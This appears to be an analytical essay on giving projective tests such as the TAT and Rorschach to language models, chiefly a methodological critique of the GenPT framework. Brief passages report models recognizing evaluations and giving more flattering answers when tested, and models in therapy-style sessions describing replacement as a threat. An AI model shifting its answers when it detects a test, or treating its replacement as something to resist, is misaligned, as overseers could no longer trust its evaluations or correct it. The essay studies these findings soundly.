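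But the formula only sets an upper limit, and a model may ignore much of the information in a description. When the researchers left out the severity of the depression and stated only that its effect on daily life was mild, the two models they tested this way still scored above the mild range in 94 to 98% of responses. Personas from two published simulators, including 400 client intake forms, also produced less varied answers than real people gave. It helped more to give the model a real person's symptom profile, including which symptoms that person did not have, and let the model put it into words. In interviews, this restored half to two thirds of the variation.

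But the same remedy strengthens the skeptic's case. A PHQ-9 score is the sum of nine symptom ratings, so if a profile states how often each symptom occurs, the model can calculate the severity. If the profile mentions only a divorce and a lost job, the model can't calculate it, but can fill in the rest from its idea of an average patient. How much GenPT's examinees had to infer therefore depends on what the "related descriptions" in their profiles say.

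## How uninformed is the examinee in practice?

Even when the label is removed from the prompt, the examinee may still get it from other information. In GenPT, the profile can describe the very trait that the label names, and a famous character's name can lead the model to recall a personality type from its training data. For the counseling clients, the profile's source records contain the risk level itself. The scorers can also get information about a character, because it may introduce itself in its story. The examinee can also tell from the system prompt's wording that it is taking a psychological test.

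### Descriptions that amount to labels

Suppose a character's label is "extraverted" and the prompt's slot for psychological traits reads "loud, craves attention, never happier than in front of a crowd". The examinee hasn't seen the label but can easily infer it. Wang and colleagues more or less accept this when they explain why questionnaires did better than GenPT on personality. They argue that the questionnaire items overlap with the wording of the profile, so a model can get from one to the other "with minimal reasoning", and in their conclusion they mention personas that "lexically expose trait labels". The examinee has the same profile in its prompt when it writes its stories.

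Whether this counts as leakage is debatable, because the profile is the intended source of the persona's personality. But a wrong reading of extraversion is more informative than a correct one, because the information was in the prompt and either the examinee didn't express it or the scorers missed it.

The counseling profiles are probably only somewhat less explicit. *AnnaAgent*, by Wang and colleagues, includes a "status" slot for details such as appetite, weight and hours of sleep, which depression questionnaires also cover. A third-party reimplementation of the system comes with a sample client, a divorced 42-year-old teacher whose listed symptoms include low self-worth and guilt. This profile strongly suggests that the model should play someone depressed, but it doesn't show whether the recorded level is 1, 2 or 3. If GenPT's profiles resemble this one, the examinee is told roughly what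 is wrong with the client but not how severe it is.

### Names the model already knows

GenPT's prompt names the anime character, and the labels come from a public website, so a model may have learned each character's four-letter type in training. Wang and colleagues do not report asking the examinee model which types it already associated with the 15 characters.

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, measured how much a name contributes to role-play in general. They tested three models, replacing the name of the character being played with a placeholder throughout the prompt. Other names stayed, so a prompt for Harry Potter would still mention his friends Ron and Hermione. After the model answered, they restored the real name so that its absence could not affect the scoring.

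Their main benchmark was CharacterEval, a Chinese collection of 8,032 questions for 77 characters, with a trained model that scores answers from 1 to 5. They focused on character consistency, the average of three scores for knowledge, one for behavior and one for manner of speaking. In a second experiment, they kept the names hidden and added each character's MBTI type to the prompt, along with definitions of the categories. The types came from three sources: the model's in-character answers to a 60-item questionnaire, Gemini's ratings of the model's open-ended interview answers, and votes on the Personality Database, the site that supplies GenPT's labels. This experiment covered only the 43 characters with a type on that site.

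| Consistency with the character | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All characters, name shown | 3.251 | 2.907 | 2.884 |
| All characters, name hidden | 3.229 | 2.913 | 2.792* |
| 43 characters, name hidden, no type given | 3.254 | 2.898 | 2.801 |
| Same, with type from questionnaire | 3.282 | 2.887 | 2.975* |
| Same, with type from interview | 3.262 | 2.884 | 2.960* |
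| Same, with type from public votes | 3.289 | 2.887 | 2.875* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the corresponding baseline.

Hiding the name made a significant difference only for GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.092 points. Peng and Chen also used RoleAgentBench, which has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. GPT-4o mini compared each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer won only if it was preferred both times. The versions with names won more often. Peng and Chen conclude that earlier role-play results may have benefited from models' memory of the characters. That seems right for GPT-4o, but the CharacterEval scores give little sign of it for the other two models.

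GPT-4o's behavior score fell from 2.839 to 2.607 and its speaking score from 3.024 to 2.938, both significantly. Its knowledge scores fell by only about 0.05 each, and none of those changes was significant, although they should have fallen most if the name mainly helped the model recall stored facts. This pattern is more worrying for GenPT than a drop in knowledge would be, because a projective test is supposed to pick up how a character behaves and talks.

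The experiment could overstate or understate how much models rely on memory. A strange placeholder might disrupt a model's answers for reasons unrelated to memory, and a made-up name would have been a fairer substitute. A model can also often identify the character it is playing without the name. Peng and Chen acknowledge that friends' names, nicknames and well-known traits can reveal who a character is. In one of their sample answers, an unnamed Draco Malfoy sneers about Potter and Longbottom's Remembrall and uses a slur from the Harry Potter books that is not in the question. So Llama's unchanged score could mean that it did not use the name, or that it recognized the characters anyway.

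Adding personality types helped GPT-4o, whichever source the types came from. Its score for "attractiveness", which covers qualities such as empathy and human-likeness, also rose, from 2.969 to between 3.052 and 3.176. Gemini's consistency barely changed, though its conversational ability improved slightly, and Llama's consistency fell by about 0.01. Peng and Chen describe the improvement as consistent, which is too strong for these numbers. Their results on RoleAgentBench do support them, since answers written with a type generally won more comparisons than they lost. Two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter series also preferred such answers for five of its characters, although their agreement with each other was only fair to moderate (kappa of 0.308 on one task and 0.415 on the other).

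Gemini's gains tended to be larger for characters with pronounced personalities. Big Five scores helped less than MBTI types, though the comparison included only nine characters on CharacterEval. Peng and Chen suspect the reason is that people discuss MBTI types much more online. If they are right, a model can probably infer more about a famous character's MBTI type from the name than about its Big Five levels.

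The result most relevant to GenPT concerns the types that the models produced themselves. GPT-4o worked these out by answering a questionnaire from a nameless profile, so the four letters added no information beyond the profile and the model's own training. Yet including them raised its consistency by 0.174 points, more than twice the gain from the public votes. Apparently a model can fail to use information in its prompt until someone puts it in a convenient form. Even a redundant label may therefore improve a portrayal, and an examinee without the label may portray the person less well than its profile would allow.

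Neither experiment tested whether models can recover a type from a name, so how much the name reveals about the type in GenPT is unknown. But the name is in the prompt, and names affect the behavior of at least one model.

### Risk levels in the clients' records

Both versions of the GenPT paper list "risk indicators" among the components of a counseling profile and identify them as the ground-truth labels. Both also state that the examinee's profile goes into the system prompt, which, taken literally, would give the examinee its own label. Elsewhere in the preprint, Wang and colleagues state that the examinee receives no ground-truth labels, so presumably they removed the risk indicators first, though they do not describe that step.

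The documentation for *AnnaAgent* doesn't settle how uninformed the simulated client is. Wang and colleagues' README for the code describes a "portrait" field that holds both the client's basic profile and the two risk scores. The prompt template in the paper has no slot for those scores, so the client probably never sees them, though it could still receive the same information in words.

Before each session, the simulated client fills in self-report scales on general health, social functioning and depression. On the package's PyPI page, Wang and colleagues explain what happens to the answers. One module reconstructs the client's earlier scale results from the profile and the case report, and another compares them with the new answers. A summary of the change then goes into the prompt's status slot. If the profile that the first module reads includes the risk scores, the label has an indirect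 path to the client:

risk score → earlier scale results → summary of change → client's prompt.

The case report might reveal something similar. In the third-party reimplementation, the sample client's report lists the categories "Anxiety Disorder" and "Low Self-Worth", and a report with the category "Depression" would include the name of the condition. But *AnnaAgent* retrieves material from earlier sessions when a counselor refers to them, so a client that only looks at pictures might never receive that material.

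The published material is not enough to tell whether any of this affected GenPT. Seeing one completed prompt for a counseling client would help considerably.

If GenPT did use the status slot, its comparison with questionnaires would have a problem even without any leaked risk score. *AnnaAgent*'s clients fill in the original Beck Depression Inventory, among other scales, and GenPT uses the second edition as its comparison questionnaire for depression. The examinee would have taken the story test with a summary based partly on its own answers to an earlier version of that questionnaire.

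### Stories that name their narrator

The interpreter and the diagnostician never receive the profile, but they can learn whose it is from a story. The conference version of GenPT illustrates the procedure with Megumin, one of the anime characters. When asked for a story about a picture, she announces that she is Megumin. The interpreter's explanation of its scores there refers to "Megumin's representation". GenPT passes these explanations to the diagnostician, which can then learn the name too.

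The preprint's scoring prompts include the examinee's answers verbatim, and Wang and colleagues describe no step that masks names. A diagnostician that sees Megumin's name and remembers her personality type could report it without using the scores. The result would count as a success for projective testing, even though it came from her name rather than from the picture, the story or the clinical scales.

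How often this happens depends on what the scorers have memorized about the characters. All three are small models and may have memorized little about minor ones. Masking the name would help, but the profile's speaking-style slot can include catchphrases, and a scorer might identify a character from those alone. Peng and Chen's results can't show how much scorers rely on names, because their experiment hid the name only from the model playing the character. The judge on RoleAgentBench received the name and the full profile in both conditions.

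Counseling clients aren't famous, so their names wouldn't help a scorer. This is a good reason to treat the results for depression and suicide risk separately from those for personality.

### The most that a story can reveal

A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on any experiment of this kind. It states that processing a message cannot add information about where the message came from. Let Y be the label, P the profile, K what the examinee model learned in training, and R the responses. If the label can influence the responses only through the profile and the model's training, then

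I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; P, K).

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side has two parts:

I(Y; P, K) = I(Y; P) + I(Y; K | P).

The first part is what someone who has never heard of the persona could infer about the label from the profile. The second is what the model's training adds once the model has read the profile. The second part should be close to zero for the divorced clerk, whom nobody has written about. If a prompt contained only the name "Megumin", the first part would be zero because the name alone doesn't indicate personality, and the model would have to rely entirely on its memory.

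Suppose, for example, that the four levels of depression risk are equally common, so that identifying a persona's level takes 2 bits. The profile reveals only whether the persona sleeps well, and everyone at levels 0 and 1 does while everyone at levels 2 and 3 does not. This rules out two of the four levels, which provides 1 bit. Even a flawless reader of the stories must then guess between the remaining two levels, and will be right half the time on average.

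Real stories would carry less than that full bit. If a bad sleeper's stories are bleak nine times in ten and a good sleeper's one time in ten, the stories carry about 0.53 bits, and the best possible accuracy falls from 50% to 45%. Clearer stories could bring accuracy back towards 50%, but no choice of pictures or scoring system could raise it above that.

| What the examinee knows | Information about the level | Best possible accuracy |
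|---|---|---|
| Only facts unrelated to depression | 0 bits | 25% |
| Whether the persona sleeps well | 1 bit | 50% |
| The risk level itself | 2 bits | 100% |

The scorers complicate this, because they have had training of their own. If Kₛ stands for what they know and ŷ for their estimate, the limit on the estimate is

I(Y; ŷ) ≤ I(Y; R, Kₛ).

When the responses contain the word "Megumin", Kₛ can supply information that her behavior never conveyed, so the accuracy of the estimate does not measure how much personality the stories expressed.

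The inequality also marks a difference between testing models and testing people. A human subject has a history that the examiner does not know, and the examiner hopes some of it will show in the stories. A model playing a persona has only its prompt and its training. It may combine them in ways the researchers did not foresee, but it has no other facts about the clerk. At best, GenPT can show that information already in the prompt or the training is still detectable after passing through stories, inkblots and clinical scales. A control experiment would be needed to find out whether the stories preserve more of that information than a direct reading of the profile does.

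Withholding the label therefore prevents the examinee from copying words such as "depression risk: 2" verbatim from its prompt into a story, provided the risk indicators really did stay out of the prompt. The examinee can still paraphrase a description of its traits or imitate a famous character from memory, and the scorers can still recognize that character. For the anime characters, withholding the label guarantees very little, because the prompt contains both a name and an account of their psychology. It could guarantee a good deal more for the counseling clients, but that depends on prompts that Wang and colleagues haven't printed.

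### Does the examinee recognize the test?

GenPT's system prompt labels the task a projective test and the persona description a "psychological profile". An examinee whose profile emphasizes insomnia and guilt could easily guess what such a test might measure, even if the ambiguous material doesn't reveal it.

The pictures are harder to disguise than the prompt, which could easily be reworded. Wang and colleagues' only evidence about the pictures is their recognition check on the classic TAT cards. The table gives the pass rates for all three kinds of question, and a low rate indicates recognition.

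| Model | Passed on identifying the picture | Passed on its standard story | Passed on background facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 93% | 62% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 40% | 41% | 7% |

Qwen seldom identified a picture, yet about three quarters of its answers on background facts counted as strong evidence that it had seen the card before. Leading questions may explain this. One asks which psychological trait "this card" is mainly used to assess, and another asks for the picture's card number in the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT). A model that had never seen the picture could infer from either question that the picture was a test card, then guess a plausible purpose or number. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with pictures from outside the TAT, which would have shown how often such questions produce false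 signs of recognition.

The preprint has a single answer from Gemini in place of the table. In it, Gemini identifies the picture as card 12F and names GenPT as a framework for testing language models. The session most likely had access to information about the researchers' project, perhaps from earlier chats. If so, the answer is weak evidence of what Gemini would recognize unaided. It does show how directly a model can connect a TAT card with the psychological testing of language models when the context points that way.

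Even so, the classic cards were probably in the training data, so replacing them was sensible. But Wang and colleagues report no results from asking models the same questions about the new pictures. New pictures should stop a model from reciting the usual story for card 12F, but they don't necessarily hide what the test is for. The new scenes have a soft, monochrome style like the old cards. The style prompt for the inkblots specifies something reminiscent of Rorschach's plates, and almost anyone would associate a symmetrical inkblot on a white background with a psychological test.

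The instructions are a further clue, because GenPT's story instructions use nearly the same words as the traditional TAT's. The inkblots don't fully protect even against memorized answers. One image prompt specifies a shape that suggests a bat or a moth, so a model that has learned to answer "a bat" to Rorschach cards could repeat that answer and it would still fit the image.

Evidence from outside psychology also suggests that models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a human comparison group. Models also did far better than chance at identifying what an evaluation was testing for. Because the models were asked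 to look for signs of a test, these results don't establish how often they would notice one unprompted. GenPT's examinee, however, is told in the system prompt that it is being tested.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more flattering answers to personality questionnaires as clues that they were being tested accumulated, but a model told to stay in character might write the same story whether or not it knew the story was for a psychologist. We can't tell from GenPT whether recognition changes the stories, because Wang and colleagues don't report a condition in which they hid the nature of the test from the examinee.

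## What stories do models tell with no assigned persona, and are they stable?

When a model takes a projective test without a persona, researchers have no label to check the reading against, so they can examine only whether the reading is stable and what it might mean. Both questions also matter for GenPT, because a model's default storytelling habits can still show when it plays the divorced clerk.

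*AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) includes a story that GPT-4o told about a TAT card. Two sisters, Eleanor and Rose, creep through the trees above a beach. Eleanor is clutching a journal that their father kept locked away, and its last entry arranges a meeting at midnight. A clinician could easily find themes of secrecy and distrust in this competent adventure story, but it's much less clear that those themes characterize GPT-4o.

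### Fifteen models and seven pictures

Dzega and colleagues collected such stories on a larger scale, using seven of the original TAT cards and 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They worded the instruction in three equivalent ways and ran each combination of card and wording three times, always in a fresh conversation. This produced 63 stories per model and 945 in total. Four models, chosen for their agreement with human experts, scored the stories on the eight SCORS-G scales.

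The highest averages, between 6.23 and 6.36 out of 7, were for understanding why people act as they do, complexity of the characters and coherence of identity. Emotional tone and investment in relationships came just below 6. The lowest averages, between 4.92 and 5.54, were for aggression, self-esteem and moral standards. Dzega and colleagues conclude that models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression". That is a strong claim, because even the lowest averages were above the midpoint of the scale. They also did not collect stories from people under the same conditions, so it is hard to say what a normal score would be.

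| Developer | Average over the eight scales |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 6.7, GPT-5 mini 6.5, o4-mini 6.1, GPT-4o mini 5.9, GPT-4.1 5.8, GPT-4.1 mini 5.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 6.2, Claude Sonnet 4 6.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.9, Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.6 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout 5.5, Llama 4 Maverick 5.2, Llama 3.2 90B 5.1 |

Dzega and colleagues report that newer and larger models consistently outperformed older and smaller ones within each family. Their totals mostly support this, but GPT-4o mini scored above the newer GPT-4.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored below its predecessor. They also list GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models averaging roughly 6.2 or more, which contradicts those models' totals of 5.8 and 5.9.

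These scores may be best understood as measures of ability, as the word "outperformed" implies. Dzega and colleagues note that, in people, the scales for complexity and social causality correlate with measures of intelligence. A model that writes richer characters will score higher on these scales, so the gap between GPT-5 and Llama may largely reflect writing skill.

The evidence that the wording of the instruction has a general effect is weak. Changing the wording had a statistically significant effect on two of the eight scales, emotional tone (p = .016) and coherence of identity (p = .034). If the scales were independent and wording made no difference, two or more of the eight tests would still be significant about 6% of the time. Neither result is significant after the usual correction for eight tests, which lowers the threshold from .05 to about .006.

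But this doesn't show that the scores are stable. The test detects wordings that shift the models as a group, so it could miss one that raises GPT-5's scores and lowers Gemini's. When Dzega and colleagues analyzed each model separately, some showed no wording effects and others showed them on as many as five scales. The average differences between wordings were below one point, which they call modest, but only 1.6 points separate the best model from the worst, so a difference of nearly one point would not be small.

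Scores can differ even more between studies. Kundu and Goswami gave 30 TAT cards to GPT-4o and Alibaba's QvQ-72B, and most of the models' SCORS-G scores fell between 3 and 5. A smaller version of GPT-4o averaged 5.9 in Dzega and colleagues' study. The two studies used different scorers and mostly different cards, and Kundu and Goswami's printed criteria stop at 5, although one GPT-4o story received a 6. A score of 4 or 6 apparently means little outside the study that produced it.

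### Why a steady average is not enough

Dzega and colleagues found narrow confidence intervals around each model's average and took them as a sign that the scores were stable and reliable. Averaging many stories makes the intervals narrow even if single stories vary a lot. Suppose one model's story scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the stories are independent, the average of 63 stories has a standard error of 0.8 / √63, or about 0.1. GenPT averages only eight stories per session, so its standard error would be 0.8 / √8, or about 0.28.

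Steady readings are also of little use if every subject gets the same one. When psychologists compare subjects, they therefore often use a stricter measure:

reliability = variance between subjects / (variance between subjects + error variance).

If the 15 averages in the table were the models' true scores and measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, reliability would be about 0.83. The averages have a variance of about 0.19 and the error variance would be 0.04, which gives 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04). Among only the ten models with averages from 5.5 to 6.1, the variance is about 0.04, so reliability would fall to about 0.5 even though the measurement would be equally precise.

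Dzega and colleagues could estimate reliability from their own data by checking whether the models rank in the same order from one repeat to the next, but they don't report this. Agreement between repeats is even more likely to mislead when models play personas. If a model told much the same story when playing the clerk, a contented teacher and a grieving widower, repeated readings would agree well without revealing anything about the three people.

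### How alike are model-written stories?

Research on fiction makes this a realistic worry. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) had ten models write two stories for each of 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. Judges then decided which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. In 28 comparisons, one model wrote the reference story, and a different model and a human wrote the other two. The human judges chose the model's story 91.1% of the time.

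The researchers then extended the comparison with an automated method based on themes, actions and outcomes. When the reference was a human story, another human's story was more similar to it than a model's only 30.8% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write something like a generic narrative, fairly close to many human ones. Such a story can be closer to most human stories than they are to one another, just as a point in the middle of a cloud can be closer to most of the other points than they are to each other.

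The pattern was stronger for four newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5). The second human story won 6.8% of the time against these models when GPT-5 was the judge and only its most confident decisions were counted.

The sameness extends to names and settings. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines 20,000 stories by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and reports that 88.3% of them contained at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions. Only about 4% of the stories in the data for the later training stages of the Allen Institute's model contained any of these words, so the model probably wasn't simply imitating that data. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), Chinese models that continued the same openings of novels also produced very similar plots, often a hero's rise,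 battle and triumph.

*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) appears to be a counterexample, but it measured similarity by shared vocabulary, and two stories can have the same plot without sharing many words. Stories written without a stereotype in the prompt had average similarities of 0.047 to 0.168 out of a maximum of 1, depending on the model, which the researchers considered acceptably diverse. They also set their baseline using other model-written stories, so they could not detect a lack of variety common to all the models.

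None of these studies used TAT cards, and a picture might make stories more varied or less. Models also differ from one another. In 18 of Thennal and Hatzel's comparisons, judges chose between a second story by the same model and one by another model, and they picked the same model's story 88.9% of the time. A test could therefore distinguish some models reliably, but it might be detecting plotting habits that have no connection to self-esteem or the handling of anger.

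### How stable are people's stories?

Psychologists have long argued about whether people's TAT scores are stable. Part of the difficulty is that the instructions traditionally encourage subjects to be imaginative. Someone who remembers last week's story may think it would be unimaginative to repeat it and invent a different one, even if nothing about the person has changed.

David Winter and Abigail Stewart tested this in 1977 by measuring the power motive, a concern with influencing others, in picture stories written a week apart. When they told people at the second sitting to write similar stories, or not to worry about similarity, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.6. When they asked for different stories, the correlation was about 0.3. In 1985, Allan Lundy retested high school students after almost a year, using instructions that removed the pressure to be original, and found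 correlations of about 0.5 for motives concerning closeness to others.

These correlations measure whether people keep their positions relative to one another, which a narrow interval around one model's average can't show. They also come from scoring systems for motives, not from SCORS-G. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of an earlier story, so it has no reason to avoid repeating it, as a person on a retest might. If the model's scores were steadier than a person's, that could explain the difference.

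Winter and Stewart asked people to tell different stories, and Thennal and Hatzel gave models a similar instruction. They showed each model all the earlier stories from its group of models and asked it to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories still resembled each other far more than they resembled human ones. Asking a model to be original may therefore change its stories less than one would hope, although this experiment compared plots and the human studies compared motive scores.

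### One sitting with the inkblots

In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) showed the ten original Rorschach cards to three models through their public chat interfaces. Each model took the test once. The table shows some of the researchers' counts.

| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Responses using the whole blot | 13 | 9 | 4 |
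| Responses with human movement | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Responses based on color alone | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Responses with human-related content | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Gemini looks quite different from the other models, with five answers based on color alone. Csigó and Cserey explain that many such answers from a person might suggest poorly controlled emotions. But each model was run only once, so we can't tell whether Gemini would give five such answers again or none.

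The models also received different instructions. GPT-4o gave usable answers to the standard question, "What might it be?", while Grok and Gemini did so only after they were given a fallback prompt to respond "as a human test-taker". That prompt assigns a minimal persona, which may explain some of the differences in the table. The preprint has the same counts but a different fallback prompt, which begins "Behave like a human".

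The researchers' conclusions changed more than their data between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, Csigó and Cserey (2025) suggested that models could now imitate an "inner world", at least in its linguistic and perceptual traces, and that projective tests might become part of AI safety screening. In the published abstract, they warn readers not to interpret the responses as evidence of an "inner world".

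Csigó and Cserey had already written in the preprint that models have no feelings, so this is mainly a change of emphasis, but a sensible one, because the counts are compatible with much simpler explanations. GPT-4o's responses included wizards, demons and masked figures, which Csigó and Cserey say might suggest narcissistic fantasies or paranoid sensitivity in a person. They also noted in the preprint that GPT-4o's responses drew on films, comics and fantasy literature. A model trained on such material may report a wizard in an inkblot because wizards are common there.

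### Sentence openings and therapy questions

Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, asked 29 models with no assigned persona to complete 20 sentence openings, such as "When a promise is broken...". Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the completions using the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory of adult development, which describes five stages of increasingly complex ways of making sense of experience. Large models averaged 3.97 and small, fast ones 3.55. Ratings also rose with release date, from stage 2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to around stage 4 or higher for most current large models.

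Xiao and colleagues describe the differences between model families as stable, but they seem to have collected each model's answers only once. They had Gemini rate each set of answers three times, which can show that Gemini rates consistently but doesn't test whether a model would answer the same way again. The upward trend resembles the one in the TAT scores, and better writing could explain both.

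In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) repeated their sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, addressing the models as therapy clients and asking open questions about their past, relationships and fears. Like a projective test, this method lets a model supply its own themes, though it isn't one in the strict sense. The models described training as a chaotic childhood, safety corrections as punishment and replacement by a newer model as a constant threat. Claude repeatedly declined the role of client.

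A later version of the study, from July 2026, covers 525 sessions. In one experiment, the researchers asked the questions either in one continuing conversation or each in a fresh chat. Coders who did not know the condition counted how often 11 themes appeared, such as shame, constraint and being replaceable. Using fresh chats made little overall difference (0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.41), but within continuing conversations the themes became more frequent as the questions went on.

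The anxiety scores were far less steady. The researchers gave the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire with a maximum score of 21, at the end of each of 100 sessions. They varied only the interviewer's style, with 25 sessions for each.

| Interviewer's manner | Average anxiety score |
|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 |
| Reframing answers, as in cognitive therapy | 14.0 |
| Neutral | 0.04 |
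| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 (24 sessions with scores) |

A clinician would consider a score of 13 moderate in a person and a score of 0 below the mild range. The models identified the questionnaire in every session, so recognizing the test can't explain the difference between the styles. A friendly therapist seems able to give a model moderate anxiety, and a reserved one seems able to remove it.

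Khadangi and colleagues argue that the persistent themes reveal a stable pattern, which they call an "alignment conflict schema". They do not claim that the models suffer. The evidence that themes recur is good, but it is harder to justify calling them characteristic of particular models. The three models' theme profiles had similarities of 0.947 to 0.971, where 1 means identical proportions. Models trained on similar text about AI and therapy might well produce the same story, especially when the questions concern failure, worth and the people who evaluate them. Khadangi and colleagues also point to differences in emphasis, such as more shame in Gemini's answers, which are better candidates for a model-specific trait than the shared story.

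### Why are the aggression scores low?

Dzega and colleagues offer competing explanations for the low scores on aggression, self-esteem and moral standards, but acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between them. Safety training may have made the models reluctant to write hostile scenes in any setting. The models may also recognize a psychological test and avoid content that would look bad, or they may lack the ability to portray anger and moral conflict well.

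Cards 12M and 13MF give some support to the explanation from safety training. Both produced relatively high scores, and Dzega and colleagues describe their scenes as fairly neutral. But when they tested candidate scoring models on human stories, some models refused to rate one story for each of these two cards, apparently because the stories involved physical intimacy and potential violence. People can evidently find disturbing material in pictures that the 15 models turned into well-adjusted stories, though two human stories are limited evidence.

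The Rorschach answers are similarly suggestive. GPT-4o and Grok each gave one aggressive answer with a milder alternative. GPT-4o saw a duel or a ritual, and Grok saw people arguing or dancing. Csigó and Cserey think the softening may reflect conversational norms and safety policies.

Desirability fits the scores less well. A high SCORS-G score for aggression means that characters handle anger well, so a model trying to impress a psychologist should write about people who get angry and resolve it sensibly, and should give them plenty of self-esteem. Yet aggression and self-esteem were two of the three lowest scales. A model that avoided unpleasant subjects without knowing how raters score them could still get these scores. Dzega and colleagues did not check whether recognizing the test changed the stories.

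Limited ability could explain why the models differed most on aggression and self-esteem, since some may portray conflict better than others, but so could differences in safety training. GPT-4o can at least write about violence when a picture suggests it. In Kundu and Goswami's study, it received the lowest possible score for aggression, on a scale where lower scores mean more aggression, for card 8BM, which shows a boy, a rifle and what looks like an operation.

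An aggression score of 4 may simply mean that a story contains no aggression. GenPT's scorer must give a 4 when a story contains no evidence for a scale, and Kundu and Goswami's criteria assign a 4 to bland or restricted self-esteem. If the scorers in the larger study followed a similar convention, stories without aggression would pull the average towards 4. For example, if half of a model's stories had no aggression and scored 4, while the rest showed well-managed aggression and scored 6, the average would be 5. QvQ-72B received a 4 for aggression on nearly every card, which could reflect steady control of aggression or a lack of it in most stories.

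Reading the stories would reveal the difference at once, but Dzega and colleagues analyzed only the scores.

Their newest models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and the Rorschach study used older ones. For newer models, the evidence comes from other kinds of tests. Thennal and Hatzel found that stories by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are still very alike, and Xiao and colleagues collected sentence completions from models such as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview included an assessment by a clinical psychiatrist. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of that report, the psychiatrist held about 20 hours of sessions and found psychological defenses, or ways of keeping uncomfortable thoughts at a distance, in 2% of responses, compared with 15% for the older Claude Opus 4. That might mean the newer model avoids difficult subjects less,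 but an interview about the model itself can't show whether its stories would contain more anger.

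## Do the readings hold steady when only the framing changes?

A depression test should give the same reading whether the subject takes it at a job interview or in no particular setting. GenPT's main reliability experiment changes the situation described to the examinee but keeps the persona the same. Wang and colleagues compare three versions. The neutral version describes no situation. The job-interview version tells the examinee to show its best self, and the counseling version places it in a confidential counseling room and asks for honest answers.

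The examinees played the 15 anime characters for personality and 15 counseling clients for depression and suicide risk. The three small scoring models rated the same GenPT responses, and questionnaires served as the comparison. Wang and colleagues expect a good test's personality and risk readings to stay steady when only the framing changes. They also expect risk readings to change when something relevant happens to the persona, which they test separately with a counseling conversation.

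### Two measures of change

Weighted kappa (κ) measures how well the ratings under a framing agree with the neutral ratings, but it doesn't show whether the changes go mostly up or mostly down. For that, Wang and colleagues use the Directional Consistency Ratio (DCR):

DCR = max(n↑, n↓) / (n↑ + n↓)

Here n↑ is the number of ratings that rise under the new framing, and n↓ is the number that fall. Unchanged ratings are not counted. If the depression level changes for 11 of 15 clients under the job interview framing, and nine of those 11 get a lower level, DCR is 9/11, or about 0.82. A value of 0.5 means that equal numbers rise and fall, and 1 means that every change goes the same way.

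In the conference version, Wang and colleagues define DCR as the share of changes in the framing's "intended direction", but their numbers don't fit that definition. They write that the counseling framing invites people to disclose distress. On the suicide questionnaire, 88% of the changes under this framing went towards better health instead, so DCR would be 0.12 by that definition. They report 0.88, which matches the preprint's formula.

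The preprint also has a scheme for reading the two measures together:

| | DCR near 0.5 | High DCR |
|---|---|---|
| High κ | Stable and unbiased | Mostly stable, but biased |
| Low κ | Noise | A real response to new content, expected after the counseling conversation |

Wang and colleagues set no cut-offs for "high" and "low". The conference version has no category for noise.

### The results

The arrows show which way most of the changed ratings moved. For depression and suicide risk, a down arrow means towards better health.

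| Target | Method | κ, job interview | κ, counseling | DCR, job interview | DCR, counseling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | Questionnaire | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.60 ↑ | 0.61 ↑ |
| | GenPT, Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 ↑ | 0.50 |
| | GenPT, Phi-4-mini | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.53 ↑ | 0.56 ↑ |
| | GenPT, Intern-S1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.55 ↑ | 0.56 ↑ |
| MBTI | Questionnaire | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 ↑ | 0.55 ↑ |
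| | GenPT, Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.55 ↓ | 0.50 |
| | GenPT, Phi-4-mini | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.70 ↓ | 0.52 ↓ |
| | GenPT, Intern-S1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.55 ↓ | 0.52 ↑ |
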